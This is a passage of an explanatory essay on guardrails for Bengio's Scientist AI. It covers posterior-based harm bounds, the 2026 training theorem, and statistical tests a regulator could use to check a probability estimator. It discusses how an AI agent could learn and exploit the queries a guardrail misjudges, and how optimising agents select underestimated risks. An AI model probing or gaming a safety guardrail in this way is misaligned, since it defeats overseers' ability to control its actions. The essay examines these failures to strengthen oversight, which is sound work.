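Like the certificate for the tank's pressure, the proof uses a supermartingale. Here the quantity is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Suppose there are only the two original theories, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the valve really is sound. The quantity starts at 1/0.9, or 1.111. A late opening, which has probability 0.1, lowers the posterior to 0.6 and raises the quantity to 1.667. A prompt opening, with probability 0.9, raises the posterior to 0.953 and lowers the quantity to 1.049. The average after the test is

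$$0.1 \times 1.667 + 0.9 \times 1.049 = 1.111,$$

the same as before. Bengio and colleagues prove that the average never rises, whatever the theories and data.

So, as with the tank, the chance that the quantity ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the posterior of the true theory has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. For a prior of 0.01, that level is 0.0005, so any cutoff below it has at least a 95 per cent chance of never excluding the true theory. No general proof could give a much better bound, because in some examples the posterior falls almost that far with probability $\delta$.

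Another version of the bound, Proposition 4.3, needs no cutoff. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that theory predicts, takes the largest product and divides it by $\delta\,P(T^*)$. This is usually too loose to be useful. If the leading theory has a posterior near 1 and predicts a 1 per cent chance of harm, and $\delta\,P(T^*)$ is 0.0005, the bound is about 2,000 per cent.

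### The cost of considering many theories

If a system considers more theories, the true one is more likely to be on its list, but each theory gets a smaller prior. Under Bengio's proposed prior of $2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits, the cutoff must be below about $2 \times 10^{-92}$ if the true theory is 300 bits long. If the sound-valve and sticky-valve theories were both this long, the valve would have to open promptly about 260 times in a row before the sticky-valve theory dropped out.

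A large dataset can supply that much evidence when two theories predict different observations. But a theory that the valve will pass every test and then burst in its first real emergency predicts the same test results as the theory that the valve is sound. The tests therefore can't lower its posterior relative to that of the sound-valve theory. If its prior is high enough to keep it above the cutoff, the bound stays at 100 per cent. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations of safe behaviour by a mentor might help.

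Keeping theories that agree about the past can also be useful. Suppose one theory predicts spills and another predicts what the spill sensor will report. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, and with a small enough cutoff both are likely to be kept. If disabling the sensor is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, the new data will fit the theory about the sensor's reports better, so the guardrail has to block the first attempt.

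### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the 10 arms is described by a known list of ten zeros and ones. There is also a hidden list of the same length, one of 1,024 possible lists. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a 1, and each actual reward varies randomly around that average. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

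A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a limit. The researchers compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

- **Knowing the truth.** A guardrail with access to the hidden list almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low. At a limit of 10 per cent, explosions were common, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.
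- **The posterior average.** This also prevented explosions at low limits and allowed many at higher ones.
- **The bound with a small $\alpha$.** This blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- **The bound with a medium $\alpha$.** This performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.
- **The bound with $\alpha$ near 1.** This rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent.

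A guardrail based on a separate theorem for independent data was about as cautious as the bound with a small $\alpha$, although the experiment didn't meet that theorem's conditions.

The theorem covers only the most cautious settings of $\alpha$. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above 0.001. In a separate run with random choices and no explosions, the bound covered the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But this frequency is an average over all actions, and for arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large.

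Bengio confirms that the experiments used toy settings where a computer can calculate the posteriors exactly. This is easy with 1,024 candidates. The results therefore provide no evidence about what happens when a neural network estimates the posteriors.

### When a network drops the true theory

Suppose the cutoff $\alpha$ is 0.0004. The true theory has a posterior of 0.0006 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while every other theory above the cutoff predicts harm with probability 0.01. The exact bound is 0.9, so the guardrail blocks the action. If a network estimates the true theory's posterior as 0.0003, the theory is excluded, the bound falls to 0.01 and the guardrail may allow the action.

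This error would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test. If the network spreads the missing 0.0003 over the other theories in proportion to their posteriors, its output diverges from the exact posterior by only about 0.0001 nats. The gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured for images were all over 1 nat. The average risk falls only from 1.05 to 1.03 per cent. The bound is much more sensitive because a small change in one posterior can remove a theory from the set over which the maximum is taken.

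A lower cutoff would allow for some error. If the regulator knew that the network never understated a posterior by more than a factor of 10, it could divide $\alpha$ by 10 and restore the guarantee. But that limit has to hold for every theory that matters, and good average accuracy doesn't ensure that it does. The GFlowNet that missed the corroded pipe understated that theory's posterior by a factor of more than 100,000.

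Even with exact posteriors, someone has to find the most dangerous theory above the cutoff. At most 2,500 theories can have a posterior of 0.0004 or more, but they may be spread among $2^{100}$ combinations of faulty valves. If the search misses the most dangerous one, the reported bound is too low. Finding a theory that predicts a 90 per cent chance of harm establishes that the bound is at least 90 per cent, but proving that it is no higher requires ruling out every other candidate. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to sample plausible theories, but warn that approximating the set above the cutoff is much harder than approximating the posterior.

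A regulator who receives such a bound therefore has to trust five things, in addition to the definition of harm:

| What the regulator must trust | What has to be true | How the valve's bound could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The theory space | It includes the true theory | Nobody thought of the corroded pipe |
| The prior | It gives the true theory a weight above $\alpha/\delta$ | The company gives corrosion a prior of 0.0001, so it drops out even after a late opening |
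| The data | They are genuine and complete | The company invents nine prompt openings and lowers the bound from 100 to 0.1 per cent |
| Convergence | The network's posteriors are accurate near the cutoff | The network reports the corroded pipe as one in a million |
| The search | It finds the most dangerous theory above the cutoff | The search stops after finding the sticky valve |

The regulator can run its own valve tests. If the list of theories is short, it can also read the theories and their priors, recompute the posterior, and examine every theory. With a network and a vast theory space, it can't check convergence by recomputing the posterior or check the search by examining every theory.

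### What the 2026 paper proves

The 2026 paper on Scientist AI deals mainly with convergence and the errors that remain during training. In its safety argument, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The argument doesn't use the maximum over theories.

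| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The Predictor converges to the exact posterior on the queries it will face | Assumed (Assumption 4.13) |
| If it does, confident answers that the exact posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved |
| The guardrail can allow for the remaining errors with a safety margin | Argued informally, given convergence (Claim 4.18) |
| The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two factors | Proved, if the second factor is finite (Theorem 5.26) |
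| Both factors are small | Argued informally |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment safe | Assumed |

Convergence limits only the share of queries with a large error, so a safety margin does not cover every query. Suppose the limit on risk is 10 per cent and the Predictor is within 1 percentage point of the exact posterior on 99.9 per cent of queries. The guardrail can then accept estimates below 9 per cent, including the valve's 8 per cent. But the remaining 0.1 per cent of queries may be concentrated among those it accepts. If the guardrail accepts only one query in a hundred, up to a tenth of the accepted queries could have larger errors. The paper also gives no way to measure the margin for a real network. Bengio's team says only that more computation reduces it.

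A margin of this kind wouldn't fix the 2024 bound either, because an error of up to 1 percentage point makes it impossible to tell whether a theory's posterior is 0.0006 or zero.

### The chance of training a dangerous network

Theorem 5.26 doesn't require the Predictor to have converged. It calls a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount over the whole deployment. It then sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. The first factor, $R_{\text{shell}}$, is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. The second, $C_{\text{bad}}$, is the most by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

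$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this share by at most $C_{\text{bad}} = 1{,}000$, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This follows because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over bands. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing.

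Bengio's team argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

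But mistakes can have a common cause. A network that has learned the two late-opening chances the wrong way round will underestimate the risk after a late opening for every valve in the plant. If one network in a hundred had this flaw, the dangerous share would be about one in a hundred, however many valves there were. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio's team acknowledges that the argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with changes to the network that barely affect its loss. The examples of shared errors in the previous section make this a serious possibility.

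The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards the Predictor for the real-world effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards the coordinated mistakes that cause harm. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate deception than from a system trained to achieve outcomes, but it offers less assurance against ordinary errors that happen to be harmful. The regulator would also need evidence that the company followed the training rules, and Bengio's team says this is difficult to certify from a network's answers alone.

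Neither factor can be computed directly in practice, according to Bengio's team. They propose training many networks from independent random starting points and searching each loss band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none couldn't certify it, because such experiments can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible networks. If researchers drew 1,000 networks at random from a band and found no dangerous ones, the true share could still plausibly be 0.3 per cent, far above one in a billion. They would also struggle to draw such a sample, because a network with random weights almost never has the low loss of a trained one. The team suggests that methods from statistical physics for estimating rare states might help.

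Even a very small product of the two factors would leave two gaps for the chemical plant. First, the theorem defines a dangerous Predictor in terms of the exact posterior, so it doesn't count hazards that the posterior misses. Second, it mainly concerns harms that require many mistakes or very large ones, whereas one wrong estimate may be enough to cause a spill. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes the paper as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and lists one-off honest mistakes among the risks that the argument doesn't cover.

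### The dispute over the premises

Bengio's team defends the assumption about the theory space by making the space extremely broad. Theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. On convergence, Bengio argues that estimators can approach the exact posterior with more computation, without unlimited data. Safety could then improve as AI developers gain computing power, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios more powerful AI makes things worse.

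In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio also compared the approach with its alternatives, saying that current methods of patching unsafe behaviour offer no strong assurance and that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. That is a good reason to develop Scientist AI, but a regulator deciding about a valve needs evidence that the premises hold for the system in question.

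The essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the 2024 bound holds only if the theory space includes the truth, a condition nobody can check independently. Checking it would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

In the valve example, suppose the pipe is corroded but the company considers only sound and sticky valves. The valve opens late in every test, so the posterior moves towards "sticky" and the bound stays at 20 per cent, while the true chance of a spill is 100 per cent. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial fallback for independent data, which is that the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and the sticky-valve theory predicts them better than the sound-valve theory even though it badly understates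 the chance of harm.

The objection is much stronger in open-ended settings than for a narrow system, where engineers can list the known ways a valve fails and outside experts can look for omissions. A space containing every computer program makes an omission less likely, but it requires the tiny cutoffs and enormous searches described above.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem, that a system can't learn what causes what from passive data alone. Plant records might show that late valve openings and spills go together. Late openings might cause the spills, in which case a new valve would prevent them, or corrosion might cause both, and a new valve wouldn't help. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people's descriptions of causes are usually right. The author answered that a system relying on such descriptions would be indexing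 human knowledge, not doing science.

Under the 2024 bound, this problem leads to caution more than to danger. If both explanations fit the records and have posterior probabilities above the cutoff, the bound uses the worse one. The company may then be unable to get approval for a safe repair until someone inspects the pipe. This protection depends on accurate posteriors, because the bound would allow the new valve if the network wrongly put the probability of corrosion below the cutoff.

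Bengio accepts that learned estimators will always make mistakes. In the same interview, he said that a clever AI agent could find questions that the guardrail answers wrongly, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. One proposed remedy is for Scientist AI to estimate a confidence interval for each probability and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This would catch errors that come with wide intervals. But if the same training produces both the estimate and the interval, a network that fails to account for the corroded pipe may give a spill risk of 8 per cent with a narrow interval.

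## Testing a probability estimator from outside

A regulator who doubts the company's confidence interval can test the network itself through *query access*, sending it data and getting answers back without seeing the weights. To learn anything, the regulator needs queries for which it already knows something about the right answer.

A regulator that can only query the network can look for contradictions between its answers, as Potash did with language models, or compare the answers with recorded outcomes. If the company also discloses the model's prior and simulator, the regulator can invent plants with known faults, simulate their readings and check how well the network's answers fit those faults. This tests whether the network matches the disclosed model's posterior, but that model may be wrong about the real plant.

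### Simulation-based calibration

One simulated case isn't enough to show whether a program computes posteriors correctly. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the true value is 0 but an unlucky measurement reads 2.1. The exact posterior centres on 1.05, so a correct program seems to have missed the true value, while a faulty program with a far wider posterior seems to have found it.

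Their method, *simulation-based calibration* (SBC), therefore looks at many cases together. For the tank with three gauge readings, it works like this:

1. Draw a pressure at random from the prior.
2. Simulate three readings at that pressure.
3. Give the network the readings and draw nine pressures from the posterior it returns.
4. Record the rank of the true pressure, which is the number of draws below it, from 0 to 9.
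5. Repeat many times and count how often each rank occurs.

If the network returns the exact posterior, then for any given readings the true pressure and the nine draws are ten independent draws from the same distribution. The true pressure is therefore equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so each rank should occur about a tenth of the time.

The pattern of ranks also shows what kind of error the network makes on average. If its posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the draws, and ranks 0 and 9 are too common. If the posteriors are too wide, the middle ranks are too common. If the network's estimates tend to be too low, high ranks are too common.

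Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar of the chart, or 200 for ten ranks, which may be too few. The crude network from earlier halves the average reading and always returns a variance of 0.5. With three readings, ranks 0 and 9 each occur about 7 per cent of the time. In 200 simulations, each occurs about 14 times instead of the expected 20, which could be chance. In 1,000, each occurs about 69 times instead of 100, which is hard to explain by chance.

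The regulator would be right to conclude that the posteriors are too wide on average, but still couldn't tell from this whether the network overstates or understates the danger.

### A network that ignores the data

Suppose a network returns the prior whatever the readings are. The true pressure also came from the prior, so the true pressure and the network's nine draws are again ten draws from the same distribution, and the true pressure is equally likely to have any rank among them. The network passes the test, even though it always puts the chance of dangerous pressure at 2.3 per cent.

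The same thing happens with single probabilities. An estimator that always gives the relief valve a 2.09 per cent chance of a spill is perfectly calibrated, because 2.09 per cent of all simulated valves do spill. Splitting the cases by test result shows the estimator's error, because the spill rate is about 8 per cent for valves that opened late and about 1 per cent for the others. Of 1,000 simulated valves, about 150 open late and 12 of those spill, while the estimator predicts 3.

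*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) proves that SBC can detect this failure, which many researchers had thought impossible, but only if the ranked quantity depends on the data. The paper recommends also ranking the likelihood, the probability of the data under each candidate value. For the tank, this means ranking the pressures by how close they are to the average reading. The true pressure is closer than a draw from the prior about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a draw from the exact posterior.

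In experiments, checking the likelihood exposed a program that returned the prior within a handful of simulations. It took about 20 simulations to detect a program that ignored one of three data points. When the program ignored one of 20 points, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed little sign of the error even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error fairly quickly, but a tester would have to think to check that point.

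The combined ranks can also be perfectly even when a network guesses too high for one group of datasets and too low for another, because the errors cancel out. Modrák and colleagues prove that for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will reveal the error. The quantity they construct is the ratio of the correct posterior to the network's, so a tester would already need to know the correct posterior to calculate it.

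### Coverage tests

SBC usually examines one unknown at a time, so a network could pass it by estimating a tank's pressure and temperature correctly on their own, even if its estimates don't reflect that the two rise together. The usual coverage test, which Hermans and colleagues applied with 95 per cent regions, can examine all the unknowns at once. A network that returns the prior passes this test as well.

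Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter version, TARP ("Tests of Accuracy with Random Points"), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*. For each simulated case, the tester picks a reference point and measures what fraction of the network's draws lie closer to it than the true value does. If the posterior is exact, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. TARP detected a bias that Lemos and colleagues had designed to escape the usual coverage test. In another experiment, 500 simulations were enough to tell a biased estimator from an exact one on galaxy images with 256 unknowns.

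They also prove that if coverage is correct for every placement of the reference points, the estimated posterior is exactly right, but a real test can try only a few placements. An estimator that returned the prior passed when they placed the points without regard to the data, but failed when they placed each point near the first observation.

Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) criticize TARP in *Conformal C2ST* for being highly sensitive to how the tester chooses these points. Lemos and colleagues found that most choices made little difference, but they agree that the choice matters when a network ignores the data. A regulator should therefore choose at least some of the points based on the data.

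Two tests can also disagree about the same network. *VROOM-SBI* (2026), which analyses signals from radio telescopes, reports that SBC flagged most parameters as failures while TARP often found almost perfect coverage on 500 test cases. The paper relies on TARP, but an exact posterior would also produce uniform SBC ranks for every parameter, so the widespread SBC failures point to a real error, though it may be small.

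### Training a second network to find the difference

A *classifier two-sample test* uses another network to look for errors. The tester makes two sets of simulated cases. The first pairs each dataset with the theory that generated it, and the second pairs each dataset with a theory drawn from the estimator's posterior. If a classifier can tell which set new cases came from more often than chance would explain, the estimator is wrong.

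This test can catch the valve estimator that ignores the data. After a late opening, the true theory is "sticky" 40 per cent of the time, but the estimator draws "sticky" only 10 per cent of the time. A classifier can therefore label a late opening paired with "sticky" as genuine. Even the best classifier would be right only 54.5 per cent of the time over all cases, so the tester needs about 1,000 new cases to distinguish its accuracy reliably from chance.

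If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimator may be right or the classifier may be poor. Bansal and colleagues reduce this problem by using the order of the classifier's scores instead of its yes-or-no classifications. Their test keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level however bad the classifier is, and can often detect errors even with a weak one. But it doesn't work if the classifier has learned nothing relevant. In their most extreme example, the test detected a wrong posterior 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

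### Why one in a million takes three million cases

Those tests look for common errors. A regulator may instead want to show that a serious failure is rare, for instance that the network almost never approves an action that then causes a spill. If each case fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on $p$:

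$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Each case needs a label that records whether it was a failure. A simulator supplies these labels automatically. Huang and colleagues' network takes 8 milliseconds per answer, so three million queries take less than seven hours. A company that tested 1,000 real valves once a day would need more than eight years to collect three million labels.

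This count can be used to limit harm, but it doesn't measure the network's error, because actions approved using the exact posterior will also sometimes go wrong. To count errors directly, the regulator would have to treat an answer as a failure when it is too far from the exact posterior. Labeling each answer would then require the calculation that the network was meant to replace.

### The next query

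The 3/n rule limits the share of failures among queries drawn from the tested distribution, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular query. Talts and colleagues state that SBC has the same limitation for single observations.

The regulator could divide the queries into groups and test each separately. With 1,000 groups, showing with 95 per cent confidence that every group's failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 990 failure-free cases per group, or almost a million in total. Each rate is still an average over its group, so the estimator could fail on a particular query even if the group passes. A guarantee for each query would need the exact posterior for that query, or a proof that bounds the error on all queries.

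Averages are especially weak evidence when an AI agent searches for the action with the lowest estimated risk, because the search tends to select actions whose risk the network underestimates. The regulator would need three billion clean cases to keep the chance of failure below one in a million for an agent that compares just 1,000 random actions.

Even that calculation assumes that the agent's candidates are random. If the agent learns what the network gets wrong, its queries no longer come from the tested distribution, and the calculation doesn't apply. The regulator can also search for queries that the network gets wrong, but failing to find any doesn't limit how many there could be.

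The company could also train its network to do well on a known test, so the regulator should keep its test cases secret. The regulator must also make sure the network it tests is the one that runs at the plant.

### Tests for one observation

Some newer tests focus on the regulator's actual dataset. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) draw a parameter value from the network's posterior for the real data, instead of from the prior, and simulate a second dataset from it. They then compute the network's posterior given both datasets and rank the drawn value as in ordinary SBC. With an amortized network, hundreds of repetitions take seconds.

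They tried this on two models of human decision-making with two sets of real brain recordings. Both networks passed ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC). On the real data, one network showed minor problems with one dataset, and the other had severely wrong posteriors for one parameter on both datasets.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Säilynoja and colleagues call passing necessary but not sufficient, and consider it very unlikely that a wrong posterior would stay consistent as data are added. But a network that always returns the prior stays consistent, because its answer is the same for one dataset as for two. Its ranks are therefore evenly distributed, and it passes unless the tester also ranks the likelihood.

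*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) adapts the classifier test to single observations. The method trains one classifier on simulated cases of every kind, then applies it to the network's draws for one observation. If the network is right for that observation, the classifier should give every draw a probability of one half. To measure how much deviation chance can produce, the method retrains the classifier on cases with shuffled labels.

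On two standard benchmarks, the false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent. For a poorly trained network on the first benchmark, the best version of the test reached its maximum detection rate with 2,000 simulated cases. A comparison test that used samples from the true posterior needed 5,000 to detect the error every time. On the second benchmark, which had more unknowns, the local tests missed more errors as the network improved, but the comparison test still caught at least 90 per cent.

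Linhart and colleagues also examined a network that infers four properties of brain tissue from simulated electrical signals. SBC detected no error, while a coverage test detected one but couldn't locate it. Using 10,000 simulated cases, the local test showed that the posterior was worst when one property was near either end of its allowed range.

If a local test fails, a good result on a broader test shouldn't reassure the regulator. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) makes this point about a version of SBC in which the tester can choose how widely to spread the simulations around the observation.

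None of these tests gives a guarantee for each query. The proof behind L-C2ST requires the best possible classifier, which Linhart and colleagues say nobody can ensure in practice. A classifier trained mostly on ordinary readings may be as unreliable on an unusual one as the network it checks.

### Harm queries without labels

The most important questions often have no labels. If a guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm. All the observed outcomes then come from actions that the network rated as safe, so they can reveal underestimated risks but not needless caution. Some harms take years to appear, and nobody would cause a disaster to check its estimated probability.

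A label is also weak evidence about a single probability. If the company opens the valve, the chance that nothing spills is almost as high with a risk of 16 per cent as with a risk of 8. The regulator would need about 130 comparable cases to tell the two apart reliably.

Simulated labels avoid these problems where a simulator exists. The theories in Scientist AI's Predictor can be English sentences, and no ready-made program draws such a theory from the prior and generates the data it implies. Using the Predictor itself to generate the cases would mainly test whether its answers agree with one another.

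### What more access adds

| The regulator also has | What it can add | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and simulator | SBC, TARP and classifier tests with unlimited labels | Rare errors, and errors that cancel out |
| Likelihood | Likelihood ranks, and reweighting of individual answers | Theories that the network never draws |
| Weights | Checks of internal summaries, and a faster search for bad queries | Errors that no check or search happens to find |

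The weights can help detect a network that ignores part of its data. Olischläger and colleagues measure how much information about the unknowns survives in the network's internal summary. Their score is close to 1 if the summary preserves every combination of unknowns, and low if it has lost one. For networks that analyse images of distant galaxies, the score was 0.61 or 0.73 with ordinary training, depending on the type of network, and at least 0.87 with their extra training loss. In an experiment on eye movements, the extra loss made the estimates more accurate but hardly changed the calibration error, so a calibration test would have missed most of the improvement.

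The regulator can use the likelihood to check how much correction an individual answer needs. In *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), a correction step accepts or rejects each draw from the network. In one comparison, it accepted 4.65 per cent of draws for an observation unlike the training data and 40 to 52 per cent for three other observations. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) uses the variation in the weights from reweighting to flag datasets for which the network's answer is too far off to repair. Neither these checks nor reweighting can reveal a theory that never appears among the draws.

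If a program can list every theory, the regulator can compare the network's estimates directly with the exact posterior. Säilynoja and colleagues had no exact posterior for their brain recordings, but *SelectPFN* (2026) has one for a set of test problems in which a network estimates the probability that each of several variables affects an outcome. The average error was 4.7 percentage points early in training and 2.8 for a larger network. The larger network selected the same set of variables as the exact calculation in about 85 per cent of the problems.

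## A checkable bound on a posterior over listed theories

Realistic systems involve too many theories for a regulator to recompute the posterior, but the company can list the ones that matter most and prove a limit on how much all the others could add. A short program can then check an upper limit on the posterior probability of harm, even if an untrusted network chose the list.

### Accounting for the theories left out

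Suppose the company wants to restart a pump after a test. It lists three theories, assigns them 95 per cent of the prior in total, and leaves the other 5 per cent for any theories it hasn't listed.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Chance of a leak | Product × chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pump | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Worn seal | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.2 | 0.00006 |
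| Cracked casing | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.000075 | 0.9 | 0.0000675 |
| Total | 0.95 | | $B$ = 0.010375 | | $A$ = 0.0001375 |

If these were the only theories, the posterior probability of a leak would be $A/B$, or about 1.3 per cent.

Let $U$ be the sum of prior times likelihood over all the unlisted theories. Nobody knows $U$, but suppose the company can prove that it is at most $T$. In the worst case, every unlisted theory predicts a certain leak, so $U$ adds in full to both sums:

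$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{data}) \;\leq\; \frac{A+U}{B+U} \;=\; 1 - \frac{B-A}{B+U} \;\leq\; \frac{A+T}{B+T}$$

The last step holds because $A$ is never larger than $B$, so the expression in the middle can only rise as $U$ rises.

The value of $T$ depends on what the company can prove about the unlisted theories:

| What the company proves about every unlisted theory | $T$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
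| Nothing | 0.05 | 83% |
| Its likelihood is at most 0.02, so it fits no better than a healthy pump | 0.001 | 10% |
| Its likelihood is at most 0.002 | 0.0001 | 2.3% |
| Its likelihood is at most 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 1.4% |

The first row needs no proof because a probability can't exceed 1. This assumes that the plant records its readings to a fixed number of digits, because a continuous measurement has a probability density instead, which can exceed 1.

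To check a claimed bound $h$, the checker does the following:

1. It confirms that the listed priors match the agreed prior and that they and the unlisted share add up to 1.
2. It recomputes each likelihood and each chance of a leak from the theory and the data.
3. It adds up $A$ and $B$ in exact fractions.
4. It checks the proof that the unlisted theories contribute at most $T$.
5. It accepts if $A + T \leq h\,(B + T)$.

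For a claim of 2.3 per cent, the left side is 0.0002375 and the right side is about 0.0002409, so the checker accepts. It would reject a claim of 2.2 per cent.

### Why more data makes the proof harder

Suppose the company repeats the test and gets the same result, which has the same chance as before under each theory. The risk based on the listed theories alone is now 0.15 per cent, because the second result is also evidence of a healthy pump. But $B$ has fallen to about 0.0002. If the company's proof about the unlisted theories covers only the first test, $T$ is still 0.0001 and the bound rises from 2.3 to 33 per cent. If the proof shows that the second result also has a probability of at most 0.002 under every unlisted theory, the bound falls to 0.25 per cent.

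$B$ shrinks like this with every long record, because even the true theory gives any particular record a tiny probability. A fair coin produces any given sequence of 1,000 tosses with a probability of about $10^{-301}$. Without a limit on the unlisted likelihoods, $T$ is simply the unlisted share of the prior. To get within one percentage point of $A/B$, the company then has to reduce that share to about a hundredth of $B$:

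| Tests with this result | $B$ | Share of the prior that the company can leave unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | $5 \times 10^{-18}$ | $5 \times 10^{-20}$ |

Under Bengio's prior over programs, a single unexamined program of 64 bits would use up the whole allowance in the last row.

The company therefore has to rule out theories in large groups. Suppose every theory in a group gives a late valve opening a probability of at most 0.1 on each test, whatever happened before. Then every theory in the group gives ten late openings in a row a likelihood of at most $10^{-10}$, even if the group is infinite. If the limit for a group is too loose, the company can split the group and try again, as neural network verifiers do with regions of inputs. But no limit below 1 can cover all programs, since one of them prints the recorded data and so gives that data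 a likelihood of 1.

Another option is to certify the posterior given a summary of the data. The probability of exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is 2.5 per cent, so $B$ stays much larger if the company reports only the number of heads. But a summary can leave out evidence. For example, the number of late openings in a year doesn't show whether they all happened last week.

### Certifying the most cautious plausible theory

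A 2.3 per cent bound on the average still allows a 90 per cent risk if the casing is cracked. Bengio and colleagues' bound covers this case because it takes the worst prediction among theories plausible enough to pass the cutoff, but it needs a different certificate. The cutoff compares posteriors with one another, so the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels and the checker only has to compare products of prior and likelihood.

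With $\alpha$ = 0.005, the cutoff is 0.005 times the total for all three listed theories, or about 0.00005. The cracked casing theory has a product of 0.000075, which is above the cutoff, so the listed theories give a bound of 90 per cent. To certify that figure, the company must show that no plausible unlisted theory predicts a higher risk. Limiting the unlisted theories' combined total to 0.0001 isn't enough, because one theory could account for all of it and predict that a leak is certain. The company must therefore limit each unlisted theory separately. If none has a prior above 0.02 or a likelihood above 0.002, none can have a product above 0.00004, which is below the cutoff, so none is plausible.

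This certificate is easier in one way, because a theory whose prior is already below the cutoff can't reach it, whatever its likelihood. Fewer than 1,000 unlisted theories can have priors above 0.00005, since their priors add up to only 5 per cent. After the second test, the cutoff drops to 0.000001 and that limit rises to 50,000. A regulator who worries that the truth is unlisted also needs a smaller $\alpha$. For a 95 per cent guarantee, $\alpha$ = 0.005 protects only against theories with a prior above 0.1, and no unlisted theory has a prior that high.

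### Certified counting

The pump example has three listed theories, but the plant with 100 valves has $2^{100}$. *Model counters* can often compute a sum over that many theories without writing out each term. They take the same kind of formula as a SAT solver and return the number of solutions. In weighted counting, each variable has a probability, and the program returns the total probability of the solutions.

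Suppose two valves are each independently sticky with probability 0.1, and a warning light comes on exactly when at least one is sticky. If the light is on, $B$ is the weighted count of `a or b`, which is 0.19. If a spill happens only when both are sticky, $A$ is the weighted count of `a and b`, which is 0.01. The posterior probability of a spill is 0.01/0.19, or about 5 per cent. The counts cover every combination, so $T$ is zero. More variables can represent chance events, such as a faulty light.

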